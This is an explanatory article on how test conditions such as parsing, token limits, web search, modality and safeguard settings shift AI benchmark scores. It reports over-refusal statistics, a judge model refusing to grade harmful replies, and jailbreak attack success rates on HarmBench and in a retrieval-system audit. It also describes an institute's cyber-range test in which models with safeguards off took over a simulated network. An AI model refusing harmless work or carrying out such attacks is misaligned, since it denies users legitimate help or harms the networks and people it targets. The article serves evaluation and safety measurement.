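# How input format, web search and citations change AI benchmark scores, and how to report them

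## What a benchmark score is and what it leaves unstated

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone do harm. The score usually appears as one number beside the model's name, but it can also depend on choices made by whoever ran the test, such as how to put the questions, how long the answers could be and whether the model could look things up. A test condition is anything about how a test is run, other than the model and the items, that can change the score.

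In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore found out how much such decisions can matter. They ran the same benchmarks on the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, in the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore got a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

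The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A parser set to read the number from one place will miss a correct answer given elsewhere, and a model that reasons at length may hit the token limit before it answers. Once the teams had aligned their set-ups, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the errors in the first run came from the set-up rather than the model's arithmetic.

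GSM8K was an easy test for strong models by then, as the network acknowledged, and no safety decision depended on the result. But even expert teams who met weekly and wrote down their choices had to compare logs to find the cause, and someone with only the three scores could not have found it.

### The parts of a score

A score depends on four things, and it helps to write them down:

S(m, I, c, r) = the average of r over the model's answers

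Here m is the model, I is the set of items, c is the conditions under which the model answers, and r is the rule that turns each answer into a mark, often 1 or 0. The choice of grader is strictly a test condition too, but r is kept separate because changing it alters only the mark a given answer receives, whereas changing c can alter the answer itself. In the GSM8K case, the token limit belongs to c and the parser to r. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also separates generating outputs from evaluating them.

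A condition effect is the change in the score when one condition changes and everything else stays the same:

effect = S(m, I, c₁, r) − S(m, I, c₀, r)

where c₁ and c₀ differ in a single setting. Some of that difference may be noise. A model's answers can vary from run to run even at "temperature zero", the setting that makes it pick the likeliest next token each time, partly because of how a provider batches requests. For that reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run each item more than once. The effect may also differ from one model to another, or depend on a second condition. Statisticians call this an interaction, and where there is a large one, it makes little sense to speak of "the" effect of, say, web search.

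### Inputs, sources and refusals

Modality is the form in which a model receives a question, whether text, image, speech or a mixture. A person can type a question, photograph it or read it aloud without changing its content. If the model's answers differ between these forms, it shows cross-modal inconsistency.

Retrieval means fetching outside documents and putting them in the model's input. Web search is retrieval from the live web. It is harder to repeat than retrieval from a closed collection because pages may change between runs. It also creates a risk of search-time contamination, where the model finds the benchmark's questions or answers online during the test. Citation behaviour covers whether, when and how a model names sources, and whether those sources exist and support its claims. Products often combine search and citation, but they are separate conditions, since a model can search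 without naming any sources or name a source from memory without fetching it.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to fulfil. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests. Declining a harmless request is over-refusal, as when a model won't tell a programmer how to "kill" a running process because it mistakes the question for one about violence. Harmful compliance is giving some or all of the harmful help that someone asked for. A response to a harmful request can also be neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, if it is vague, mistaken about the topic or plainly useless to the person asking.

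Sorting free-text replies into these classes takes judgement, and evaluators now often leave it to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built *HELM Safety*, a Stanford collection of five safety benchmarks, they found that some candidate judges refused to grade. On the hardest case they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict on 72.8% of the replies, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Claude tended to refuse when the tested model was weak and its replies were more harmful, so an evaluator who dropped the ungraded replies without reporting it could make the worst models look better than they were.

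### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on 200 factual questions and 200 requests for harmful help, first with web search off and then with it on, and changes nothing else. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented results | Search off | Search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: correct | 130 (65%) | 160 (80%) | +15 points |
| Factual questions: wrong | 58 (29%) | 36 (18%) | −11 points |
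| Factual questions: refused | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) | −4 points |
| Harmful requests: refused | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) | −15 points |
| Harmful requests: harmful help given | 14 (7%) | 32 (16%) | +9 points |
| Harmful requests: answered without harmful help | 6 (3%) | 18 (9%) | +6 points |

Search makes this model more accurate but less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reported alone, the accuracy would make search look like an improvement and the refusal rate would make it look dangerous. A pooled score would be worse than either because it would hide both changes. If the evaluator counts correct answers and refused harmful requests as successes, the model succeeds on 310 of 400 items (77.5%) with and without search, so search seems to have no effect.

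A company could mislead readers by reporting the 80% accuracy from the run with search alongside the 90% refusal rate from the run without it. Both figures would be true, but the model never achieved them together, and a customer has to use it in one configuration or the other.

In the finer rows, refusals fell by 30 but harmful answers rose by only 18, so the refusal rate alone overstates the damage. At most 12 of the extra correct answers to factual questions can come from questions the model had previously declined. The other 18 or more must come from questions it had got wrong, which is a different kind of improvement.

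The last column gives the change in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Relative change divides that difference by the starting value, which can make the same result sound quite different. Harmful help rose from 7% to 16%, an increase of 9 points, or 129% in relative terms. Refusals fell by 15 points, but only 17% in relative terms, because they started much higher. Both units are valid, but a reader needs the two raw percentages to convert one into the other.

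The number of items also matters. With 200 requests in each run, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is a little under four points, assuming the runs are independent. That is small enough to distinguish a 15-point fall from sampling noise, but not a two-point fall.

### Two tests called HarmBench

HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and its name now covers two tests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares automated ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image, and applies 16 methods to the text-only models. One method is to make the request as written, and the rest are adversarial. A version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained as a grader judges most behaviours, while a separate matching program checks for copyrighted text. An attempt counts as a success if the model does what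 the request asks or clearly tries to, even if the code it writes would not run. The score is the attack success rate, so lower is better.

HELM Safety uses the name HarmBench for a simpler test. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, part of a database of benchmark results, HELM prompts models for each behaviour directly and uses its own grader. In the version that Kaiyom and colleagues describe, the score is the average from two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and runs from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a safer model. On the original test, which uses different prompts and a different grader, a higher score means a less safe model. The database has a separate page for the original, also titled *HarmBench*, which covers about 29 models and 140 behaviours under all 16 methods. The page for HELM's version covers 81 models and 400 behaviours.

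Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on the plain requests and again on requests that one adversarial method had altered. Every model scored lower on the altered requests, by an average of 19.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell 35.2 points, from 0.633 to 0.281, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 10.2 points, from 0.981 to 0.879. The researchers report the average fall as 25.9% because they averaged the relative changes.

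The comparison between models depends on whether a drop is reported as a percentage or in points. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B had nearly the same relative drop, 31.5% and 30.4%, but Haiku fell 28.8 points and Mixtral only 13.7, because Mixtral started lower, at 0.451. Relative change also depends on whether it is calculated from the score or from the shortfall from a perfect score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score fell by 10.4%, while its shortfall grew more than sixfold, from 0.019 to 0.121.

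These details are easily lost when someone copies a score. In a sheet of safety indicators from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed HarmBench scores of 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok-4. The institute credited HELM and gave the release number, so a careful reader can trace the figures. GPT-5's 0.98 is a score for plain requests, but a reader who knows HarmBench only from the 2024 paper could easily take it to mean that the model withstood nearly every adversarial attempt.

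In the original paper, Mazeika and colleagues write the attack success rate as ASR(y, g, f), for a behaviour y, a method g and a model f. This notation omits the token limit and the classifier, which appear only in the formula that defines the rate. The team found that changing the token limit alone could move the rate by up to 30% under the simple text-matching graders of earlier work, and that earlier papers had used different limits. They called comparisons across those papers "effectively meaningless", and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens and built a grader less sensitive to it.

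### Three faults that look alike

When a score comes without its conditions, something different may have gone wrong in each case, and the remedy depends on what it was.

Sometimes a benchmark has been run under only one set of conditions. HELM's HarmBench scores come from typed requests and may be sound for those, but they don't measure how a model responds when the same requests are read aloud or when it has web search. Finding out would require running the test again under those conditions, not just describing the original test more fully.

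In other cases the evaluator varied the condition but left it out of the write-up. The company in the invented example has both runs on file and publishes half of each. This is the easiest fault to fix, because the evaluator only has to publish what it already has, but an outsider cannot easily distinguish it from the case where there was no second run. Evaluators also have little established practice to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

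The hardest fault to spot is a condition that changed together with something else. The institutes reported one such case in full in their 2024 joint exercise. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the US team scored 82.7 and the UK team 73.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The US team had used chain of thought and more prescriptive instructions, while the UK team had used neither. Working out how much each difference contributed to the 9.4-point gap would require another run that changes only one of them.

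Full disclosure at least shows that two things changed. A researcher prompted by the joint exercise to look further nearly missed such a change. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 study of six models, tested how safety scores respond to a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks or makes repeated calls. One scaffold, which divided each task among several calls, appeared to lower safety scores by 7.3 points. The researcher then traced 1,285 of those calls and found that the splitting had removed nearly all the multiple-choice options, so the model was getting open questions. Restoring the options eliminated between 40% and 89% of the loss. The 7.3-point drop was measured correctly, but much of it came from the answer format, a separate test condition that the researcher had not meant to change.

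## Four views on the conditions a score should come from

Evaluators disagree about which conditions to test models under. Some want to test every model under the same conditions, usually typed questions and no tools, so that differences in scores reflect differences between the models. Others would test the product people use, with its search engine, documents and filters. Those who assess danger often want the conditions that bring out the most ability, because underestimating a dangerous model could let it through. Some accept any conditions that suit the test's purpose, as long as the evaluator publishes them with the score.

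The same organisation can hold more than one of these views. NIST, for example, has one programme built on common tests and a draft framework built on customised ones. But an evaluator who has one budget and can report only one headline number has to choose one view.

### Comparability, external validity and elicitation

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines the three conflicting aims. It covers automated capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but its terms apply to both.

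A test procedure is comparable if it supports meaningful comparison across models, versions or dates. The network holds that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but that the conditions under which models answer need to match only when the purpose of the test requires it.

External validity is how well test results carry over to the real world. The network advises evaluators to copy the conditions of use as closely as is practical. If a model will answer customers, the test's prompts, conversational style and task difficulty should resemble those of customer conversations.

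Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings after training to measure a model's abilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective". That level is often, but not necessarily, the most the model can do. The network wants some elicitation even in tests of typical performance, because a poor prompt can make a model look worse than its users would find it.

In the notation of the previous section, the three aims ask for different quantities:

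comparison of models a and b = S(a, I, c, r) − S(b, I, c, r)

performance in use = S(m, I, c_use, r)

elicited capability = the highest S(m, I, c, r) over all the conditions c that the evaluator tries

The first needs the same c for both models. If the two products come with different search engines, that c cannot be the condition of use for both. The best prompt for one model also may not be the best for the other. As the network points out, testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Tuning the prompt for each model solves that problem, but the gap between their scores may then reflect how hard the evaluator worked on each. Evaluators can partly address this by giving each model the same number of attempts and the same budget, while letting the settings differ.

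Elicitation also conflicts with external validity. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may reword prompts between runs to reduce refusals, but ordinary users encounter those refusals, and few will spend a week rewording their prompts.

Tuning also makes a score less precise, because it leaves fewer questions to test on. A prompt tuned on a set of questions will tend to do better on those questions than on new ones, so the network suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the other 20–30%. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions. With 50 questions and accuracy near one half, the standard error is about 7 points, twice what it would be with all 200.

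### Holding conditions fixed

A buyer choosing between two models cannot tell which is better from a test that gives each a different search engine, because the test does not separate the model's effect on the score from the engine's. Typed questions without tools leave the fewest other factors that can affect the score, and they avoid the changing pages and search-time contamination of the live web. HELM Safety takes this approach, which is why one table of its HarmBench results can include so many models.

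NIST took up the same idea in July 2026 with an evaluation programme called AITE. According to CDO Magazine, the agency supplies common datasets, scoring methods and metrics, and keeps the evaluation data out of model training. Organisations can submit their own data to see how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model to compare it with competitors. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* presents the hidden data as the main advantage over public benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised questions it never saw. The programme starts with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so fixed conditions do not have to be limited to text, although they usually have been.

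The drawback of identical settings is that the score may describe a setup no customer uses. A company that buys a model for its search features learns little from a test with search off. Identical settings can also treat models unequally. For instance, a single token limit penalises models that reason at length but not those that reason briefly. Supporters can reply that a known, constant distortion is easier to accept than an unknown one that varies by model. That holds only if the distortion is about the same size for each model, which needs to be tested.

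### Testing the system people use

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies, had a practical reason to distrust scores from testing a model alone. It was preparing to release a system that answers questions using World Bank documents. The system runs on Apertus, an open-weight Swiss language model whose developers leave it to deployers to protect against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A safety score for Apertus alone would therefore omit the protections UNICC was expected to add.

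*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole system, including the retrieval step and the refusal filters. For comparison, it also tested GPT-5 in the same retrieval set-up with the same prompts.

| Result | Apertus system | GPT-5 in the same set-up |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success, official classifier | 2.19% | 0.00% |
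| HarmBench attack success, second judge | 12.81% | 0.31% |
| Off-topic questions refused | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| On-topic but unanswerable questions refused | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers, one fact from one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers, synthesis questions | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| False premises corrected | 7.3% | 18.2% |

The HarmBench result is weaker evidence for testing the deployed system than its main figures suggest. Apertus alone has a published attack success rate of 31.9% on direct requests, and the same classifier gave the full system 2.19%, or seven of 320 responses. But the classifier returned errors on 47.5% of the system's answers because they were too long, and the 2.19% counts those answers as safe. Excluding them raises the rate to about 4.2%. The second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded every answer and flagged 41, including 31 that the first classifier had failed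 to grade.

Deployment probably made Apertus safer on this test, but by less than the first comparison suggests. The fall is 30 points by the official classifier and 19 by the second judge, and the 19 is not a like-for-like figure either, because only the official classifier graded the base model. The choice of grader matters just as much to the comparison with GPT-5, which Apertus trails by 2.19 points according to the paper's abstract and by 12.5 points according to the second judge.

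Reading the answers revealed behaviour that a test of the bare model would have missed. When asked how to set up a card-skimming device, the system discussed credit information systems in Chile. The official classifier counted that reply as one of seven successful attacks. Dandapani and colleagues read all seven and judged only two to be deliberate compliance, both invented stories about American politicians.

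A system's intended use can reverse what counts as a good answer. Researchers normally use TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to measure accuracy. But UNICC wants its system to decline any question that can't be answered from the World Bank documents, so this audit counted any answer to the 200 TriviaQA questions as a failure, even a correct one. GPT-5 did well by refusing most of them, which would lower its score on a general-purpose leaderboard. Asked about a character in a British sitcom, Apertus said that the documents did not mention the character, then made up a name.

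Apertus showed a different weakness on questions based on one or more documents, where it often attached real figures to the wrong subject. When asked about World Bank support for three African countries, it reported Comoros's sum as Madagascar's and Mozambique's as Comoros's. Both systems wrongly refused fewer than 5% of these questions and scored almost the same on a measure of how closely their wording resembled the reference answers.

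The team also ran GPT-5 without any documents on 110 questions about the same material. When the question opened with a true statement from the documents, GPT-5 gave the expected answer 67.3% of the time without retrieval and 21.8% with it. The opening statement probably contained much of the answer, and GPT-5 without retrieval went along with it, while the retrieval system tried to answer from its sources and withheld an answer when the right passage was missing. An institution may prefer the retrieval system despite its lower score.

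Dandapani and colleagues accept that their numbers hold only for the configuration they tested. Any change to the filters, the retrieval step or the model requires another run. Their test used single questions rather than conversations, nearly all in English, and planted no hostile text in the documents, so it didn't fully reflect real use. UNICC was also testing its own system, so an outside team would need to repeat the work before a sceptical buyer relied on the results.

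NIST has turned this approach into a general method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts from what it needs to know and builds its own assessment out of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" tied to the concepts it wants to measure. In the UNICC audit, the off-topic questions might be an event, and the judge that sorted the replies might be a tool. The concept behind a block might be the system's ability to stay within its documents.

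Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages of NIST's draft framework: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The draft cites Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and Marks has seen this happen to risk assessments that turned into box-ticking.

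Marks also concedes that auditors, executives and regulators have good reason to want consistency. If every organisation builds its own assessment, two suppliers may give a buyer careful reports that have no test in common. Custom testing is also expensive, particularly when it involves people. In an earlier pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model testing, field testing and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. It then collected expert judgements and the testers' own impressions. This is much closer to real use than a list of typed questions, but few evaluators could afford to repeat it for every new model.

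### Bringing out the most capability

Understating a model's dangerous capabilities can do more harm than overstating them. An overstatement may lead the developer to delay a release or add safeguards it didn't need, while an understatement may give anyone with an account access to a dangerous tool. Refusals make understatement more likely, because a model that refuses to attack a network during a test may still be able to attack one for someone who later finds a way around the refusals.

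The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed this reasoning in Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and AISI planted no way into it. The model starts on an attacker's machine with no login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost its twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

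AISI stated the conditions next to the result. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and warned that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's other caveats. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a set of Windows defences, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A router configuration error also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

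Switching off the safeguards is elicitation, because it brings out ability the model already has. The absent security team and faulty router instead make the target weaker, so a company with a well-staffed security team could fairly object that the result overstates the threat to its network. AISI itself noted that a network with no cloud services is unusual today.

AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on these results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A serious attacker could easily spend more. An elicited score is the best result among the conditions somebody tried, so it is a lower bound on the model's ability on that task. People sometimes call this approach "upper-bound testing", which is misleading for that reason.

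A score measured with safeguards off does not estimate how often harm will happen in practice, and it can make a product sound far more dangerous than its customers will find it. The approach also requires the developer's cooperation when a model is closed, because an outside researcher with an ordinary account cannot turn off the safeguards. If the developer declines, the most alarming score goes unmeasured.

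### Publishing the conditions with the score

People who put disclosure first would let evaluators choose the test conditions but insist that they describe them in full. If a buyer, a hospital and a security agency want to know different things, a rule that imposes one set of conditions will fail at least two of them. Such a rule will also become outdated as products gain tools that nobody foresaw when it was written. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar approach, offering a structure for describing evaluations that avoids "rigid formats" and aims at both transparency and comparability. The international network takes a similar position on safeguards. It allows evaluators to test with them on or off, and asks them to record their choice and justify it by the purpose of the test.

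The Zero Energy report, for example, shows that its test had no security analysts on watch. A reader whose network has a night shift of analysts can discount the result for that reason, while a reader who runs a small office with nobody on watch has less reason to. The score alone, "12 out of 12", would not give either reader enough information to make that adjustment.

Under this arrangement the reader has to do work that the evaluator would otherwise have done, and sometimes that work is impossible, as with the institutes' two SQuAD2.0 runs, where more than one setting differed. Freedom of choice also lets a company try ten configurations and publish only the one with the most favorable result. Even a complete and honest description of that configuration leaves out the other nine. To address this, the network proposes keeping a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.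 It also considers preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments before testing begins, to be best practice.

Coverage for the public also leaves out test conditions. Zorz spent a good part of an article on them, but the EconoTimes headline mentioned the twelve completed tests and did not mention that safeguards were missing.

### One model, several correct scores

The invented model in the previous section gave harmful help on 14 of 200 harmful requests with search off, and on 32 with search on. Suppose its maker sells it with search on and adds a filter that blocks 24 of those 32 replies. Suppose also that a government institute obtains a version without refusal training, tunes the prompts, and gets harmful help on 164 of the 200 requests.

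| What the reader wants to know | Conditions | Harmful help given (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| How does this model compare with others? | Typed requests, no search, default safeguards | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| What will the product do when someone asks for harm? | Search and filter on, as sold | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| What could it do for someone who got past its safeguards? | Search on, refusal training removed, prompts tuned | 164 of 200 (82%) |

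An evaluator who favours disclosure could publish any or all of these rows, as long as each score appears with its entry in the middle column. All three scores are correct, but it would be a mistake to quote the 4% as proof that the model has no dangerous knowledge, or the 82% as a forecast of what customers will see.

Two of OpenAI's models are a real case in which the safety ranking reverses depending on the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the safer of the two judged by refusals, but much the more dangerous judged by what each model did to the Zero Energy network with safeguards off. The two tests set different tasks, so nobody should subtract one figure from the other, but the results don't contradict each other. Astra's refusals matter more than Sol's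 because Astra can do more harm when it doesn't refuse. For the same reason, the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse deserve more attention than the same share would from a weaker model.

Even "as people use it" covers several conditions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same model can refuse one user and help another with the same request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company offered vetted security defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Anthropic has described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a single model with two levels of safeguards, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Evaluators therefore need to state which customers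 a deployed model's refusal rate applies to.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about what a score is for, which experiments can't settle. The rest depends on facts that evaluators can measure, starting with the size of the effects. If reading a question aloud or turning on search changes scores by only a point or two, the choice of conditions matters little, and evaluators can use typed questions without tools because they are easier to run. If the effects are tens of points, as the effect of moving from the bare model to the full system seems to have been for Apertus, a text-only score is a poor guide to how the product performs.

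Large effects might also be a temporary weakness of older models. The UNICC audit offers weak evidence both for and against this. Apertus scored about ten points lower on synthesis questions than on single-fact questions, while GPT-5's score did not drop, so the stronger model handled the harder task better. But GPT-5 scored 45 points lower on the true-premise questions when it had documents to consult. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a condition effect measured on it may since have shrunk, vanished or reversed.

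For comparing models, the size of a condition's effect matters less than whether it is the same for every model. A condition that lowers every score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, so a buyer who relied on a test with fixed conditions still picks the right model. But an interaction, where a condition affects some models more than others, can change which model ranks first. The case for fixed conditions is strongest if such changes are rare, or happen only between models whose scores were already too close to separate.

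The case for disclosure also depends partly on cost. Recording a setting is nearly free, but measuring its effect takes another run. Three modalities, with search on or off, citations required or not, and safeguards on or off, make 24 combinations. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000 for the model alone, so even a well-funded institute would hesitate to test every combination. The network does not say which checks an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

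It is also unclear how much readers can do with the reported conditions. Even the institutes needed each other's logs to explain the gap between their GSM8K scores, and a buyer who sees only a line of settings under a table has much less information.

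## Whether text, images and speech give the same accuracy

The effect of modality is easy to test because a question's content can stay the same while its form changes. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on the same questions as typed text, as an image of that text and as a mixture of the two. Its benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), draws questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from the school science test ARC and from GSM-Symbolic, a variant of the GSM8K word problems. The team also generated 150 new equation puzzles. In the mixed form, a multiple-choice question appears as an image with its options as text, while a word problem has its facts as an image and its final question as text.

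A model that gets an image question wrong may simply have misread the image. To rule this out, the researchers used clear black letters on white, left out questions longer than 800 characters and had each model transcribe every image in a separate run. Their main results cover only the questions for which the model copied every letter and digit correctly. Even so, a model that copies an image correctly could still misread it while solving the problem.

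The prompts for all three formats included an instruction to reason step by step. But GPT-5-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran with their thinking modes off, so the results don't show how these models perform when they can think at length.

### Three measures of consistency

REST reports three measures alongside ordinary accuracy:

Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) = questions given the same answer in all three forms ÷ all questions

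Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) = questions solved in one or two forms but not all three ÷ questions solved in at least one form

Max Modal Coverage (MMC) = questions solved in at least one form ÷ all questions

Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions as follows.

| Invented question | Correct answer | Text | Mixed | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | A | A | A |
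| 3 | C | C | C | D |
| 4 | D | A | A | D |
| 5 | B | C | C | C |

The model gives the same answer in every form to questions 1, 2 and 5, so its RER is 3/5, or 60%. It solves questions 1 to 4 in at least one form, so its MMC is 4/5, or 80%. It fails two of those four, questions 3 and 4, in at least one other form, so its CFR is 2/4, or 50%. Its accuracy is 60% in each form, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that modality made no difference.

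Question 5 counts towards the RER even though the model got it wrong every time. MMC is lenient in another way, because the model gets three attempts at each question. Random guessing among four options would give an MMC of 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. MMC is more informative on open-ended questions such as those in GSM-Symbolic, where Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three.

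### How much the answers varied

The RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The table lists the RER for nine of the 15 models, with their accuracy on text and on images.

| Model | RER | MMLU: text / image | GSM-Symbolic: text / image | New equations: text / image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 89.3 / 87.8 | 95.1 / 94.1 | 98.7 / 97.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 90.1 / 85.1 | 95.6 / 94.1 | 96.7 / 97.3 |
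| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 83.3 / 83.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 | 87.2 / 75.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 82.9 / 83.0 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 84.4 / 77.0 | 91.4 / 89.0 | 65.3 / 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 81.6 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 50.5 | 42.7 / 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 68.0 / 57.2 | 82.2 / 67.4 | 75.2 / 57.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 47.0 / 31.4 | 76.5 / 54.5 | 13.3 / 17.3 |
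| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 29.5 / 25.3 | 15.5 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.0 |

Twelve of the 15 models scored higher on text than on images on MMLU, and twelve did on GSM-Symbolic. Misreading the images explains little of this gap, because no model's RER changed by more than 1.6 points when the researchers put the wrongly transcribed questions back in.

Low ability explains more of the inconsistency. The overall RER is an unweighted average across the four question sets, so the 150 equation puzzles count as much as all of MMLU. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was consistent on 87.6% of the ARC questions and 13.3% of the puzzles. A model that can't solve a puzzle will seldom give the same wrong number three times, so weak algebra accounts for part of the apparent modality problem at the bottom of the table.

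The puzzles tested for memorisation. MMLU questions may have appeared as text in the models' training data, which would favour the text form, but the puzzles did not exist when the models were trained. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 12 points lower when the puzzles were shown as images rather than text, and Gemma-3-4B scored nearly 18 points lower, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

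The puzzle results of Van Sprang and colleagues do not support their conclusion that models "inherently perform better" through text. Nine models did better on text and six on images, and the small InternVL3-2B scored 14.0% on text and 33.3% on images. Several of the other differences amount to one or two puzzles.

The strongest models in the study lost little accuracy on images. GPT-5-mini lost between 1.0 and 1.5 points on the three established tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0.6 and 5.0. InternVL3-14B did slightly better on images in all three. Differences like these can change the ranking of models whose scores are close. Someone choosing between strong models for clean, printed questions could reasonably use text scores as a guide to image accuracy.

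That person would still get different answers to some questions. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini lost only 1.5 points but changed its answer in at least one form on 14.2% of the questions. Some of those changes may be run-to-run noise, particularly as the team could not set this model's temperature. Asking each typed question twice would show how often the answer changes even when the format stays the same.

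Photographs are harder than printed text. GPT-5-mini answered yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a bishop could take a pawn, with each position shown as a photograph, a diagram or a written description. It scored 96.4% on the descriptions, 94.0% on the diagrams and 61.5% on the photographs. Larger models did not solve the problem. On REST, InternVL3 had an RER of 80.8% with 78 billion parameters and 78.4% with 14 billion.

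### Resolution, colour and font

A second benchmark, REST+, varies the appearance of the image. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten images. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth is in colour. The best RER falls to 72.1%, for InternVL3-14B, and GPT-5-mini's falls to 67.6%. A drop is unsurprising because many more answers now have to match.

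Low resolution reduced some models' accuracy mainly by making the text hard to read. When resolution dropped from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of images Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed perfectly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 73.4%. On the images it transcribed correctly, accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.1%. GPT-5-mini lost 3.5 points on correctly transcribed images, so low resolution seems to reduce its accuracy even when it reads the text correctly.

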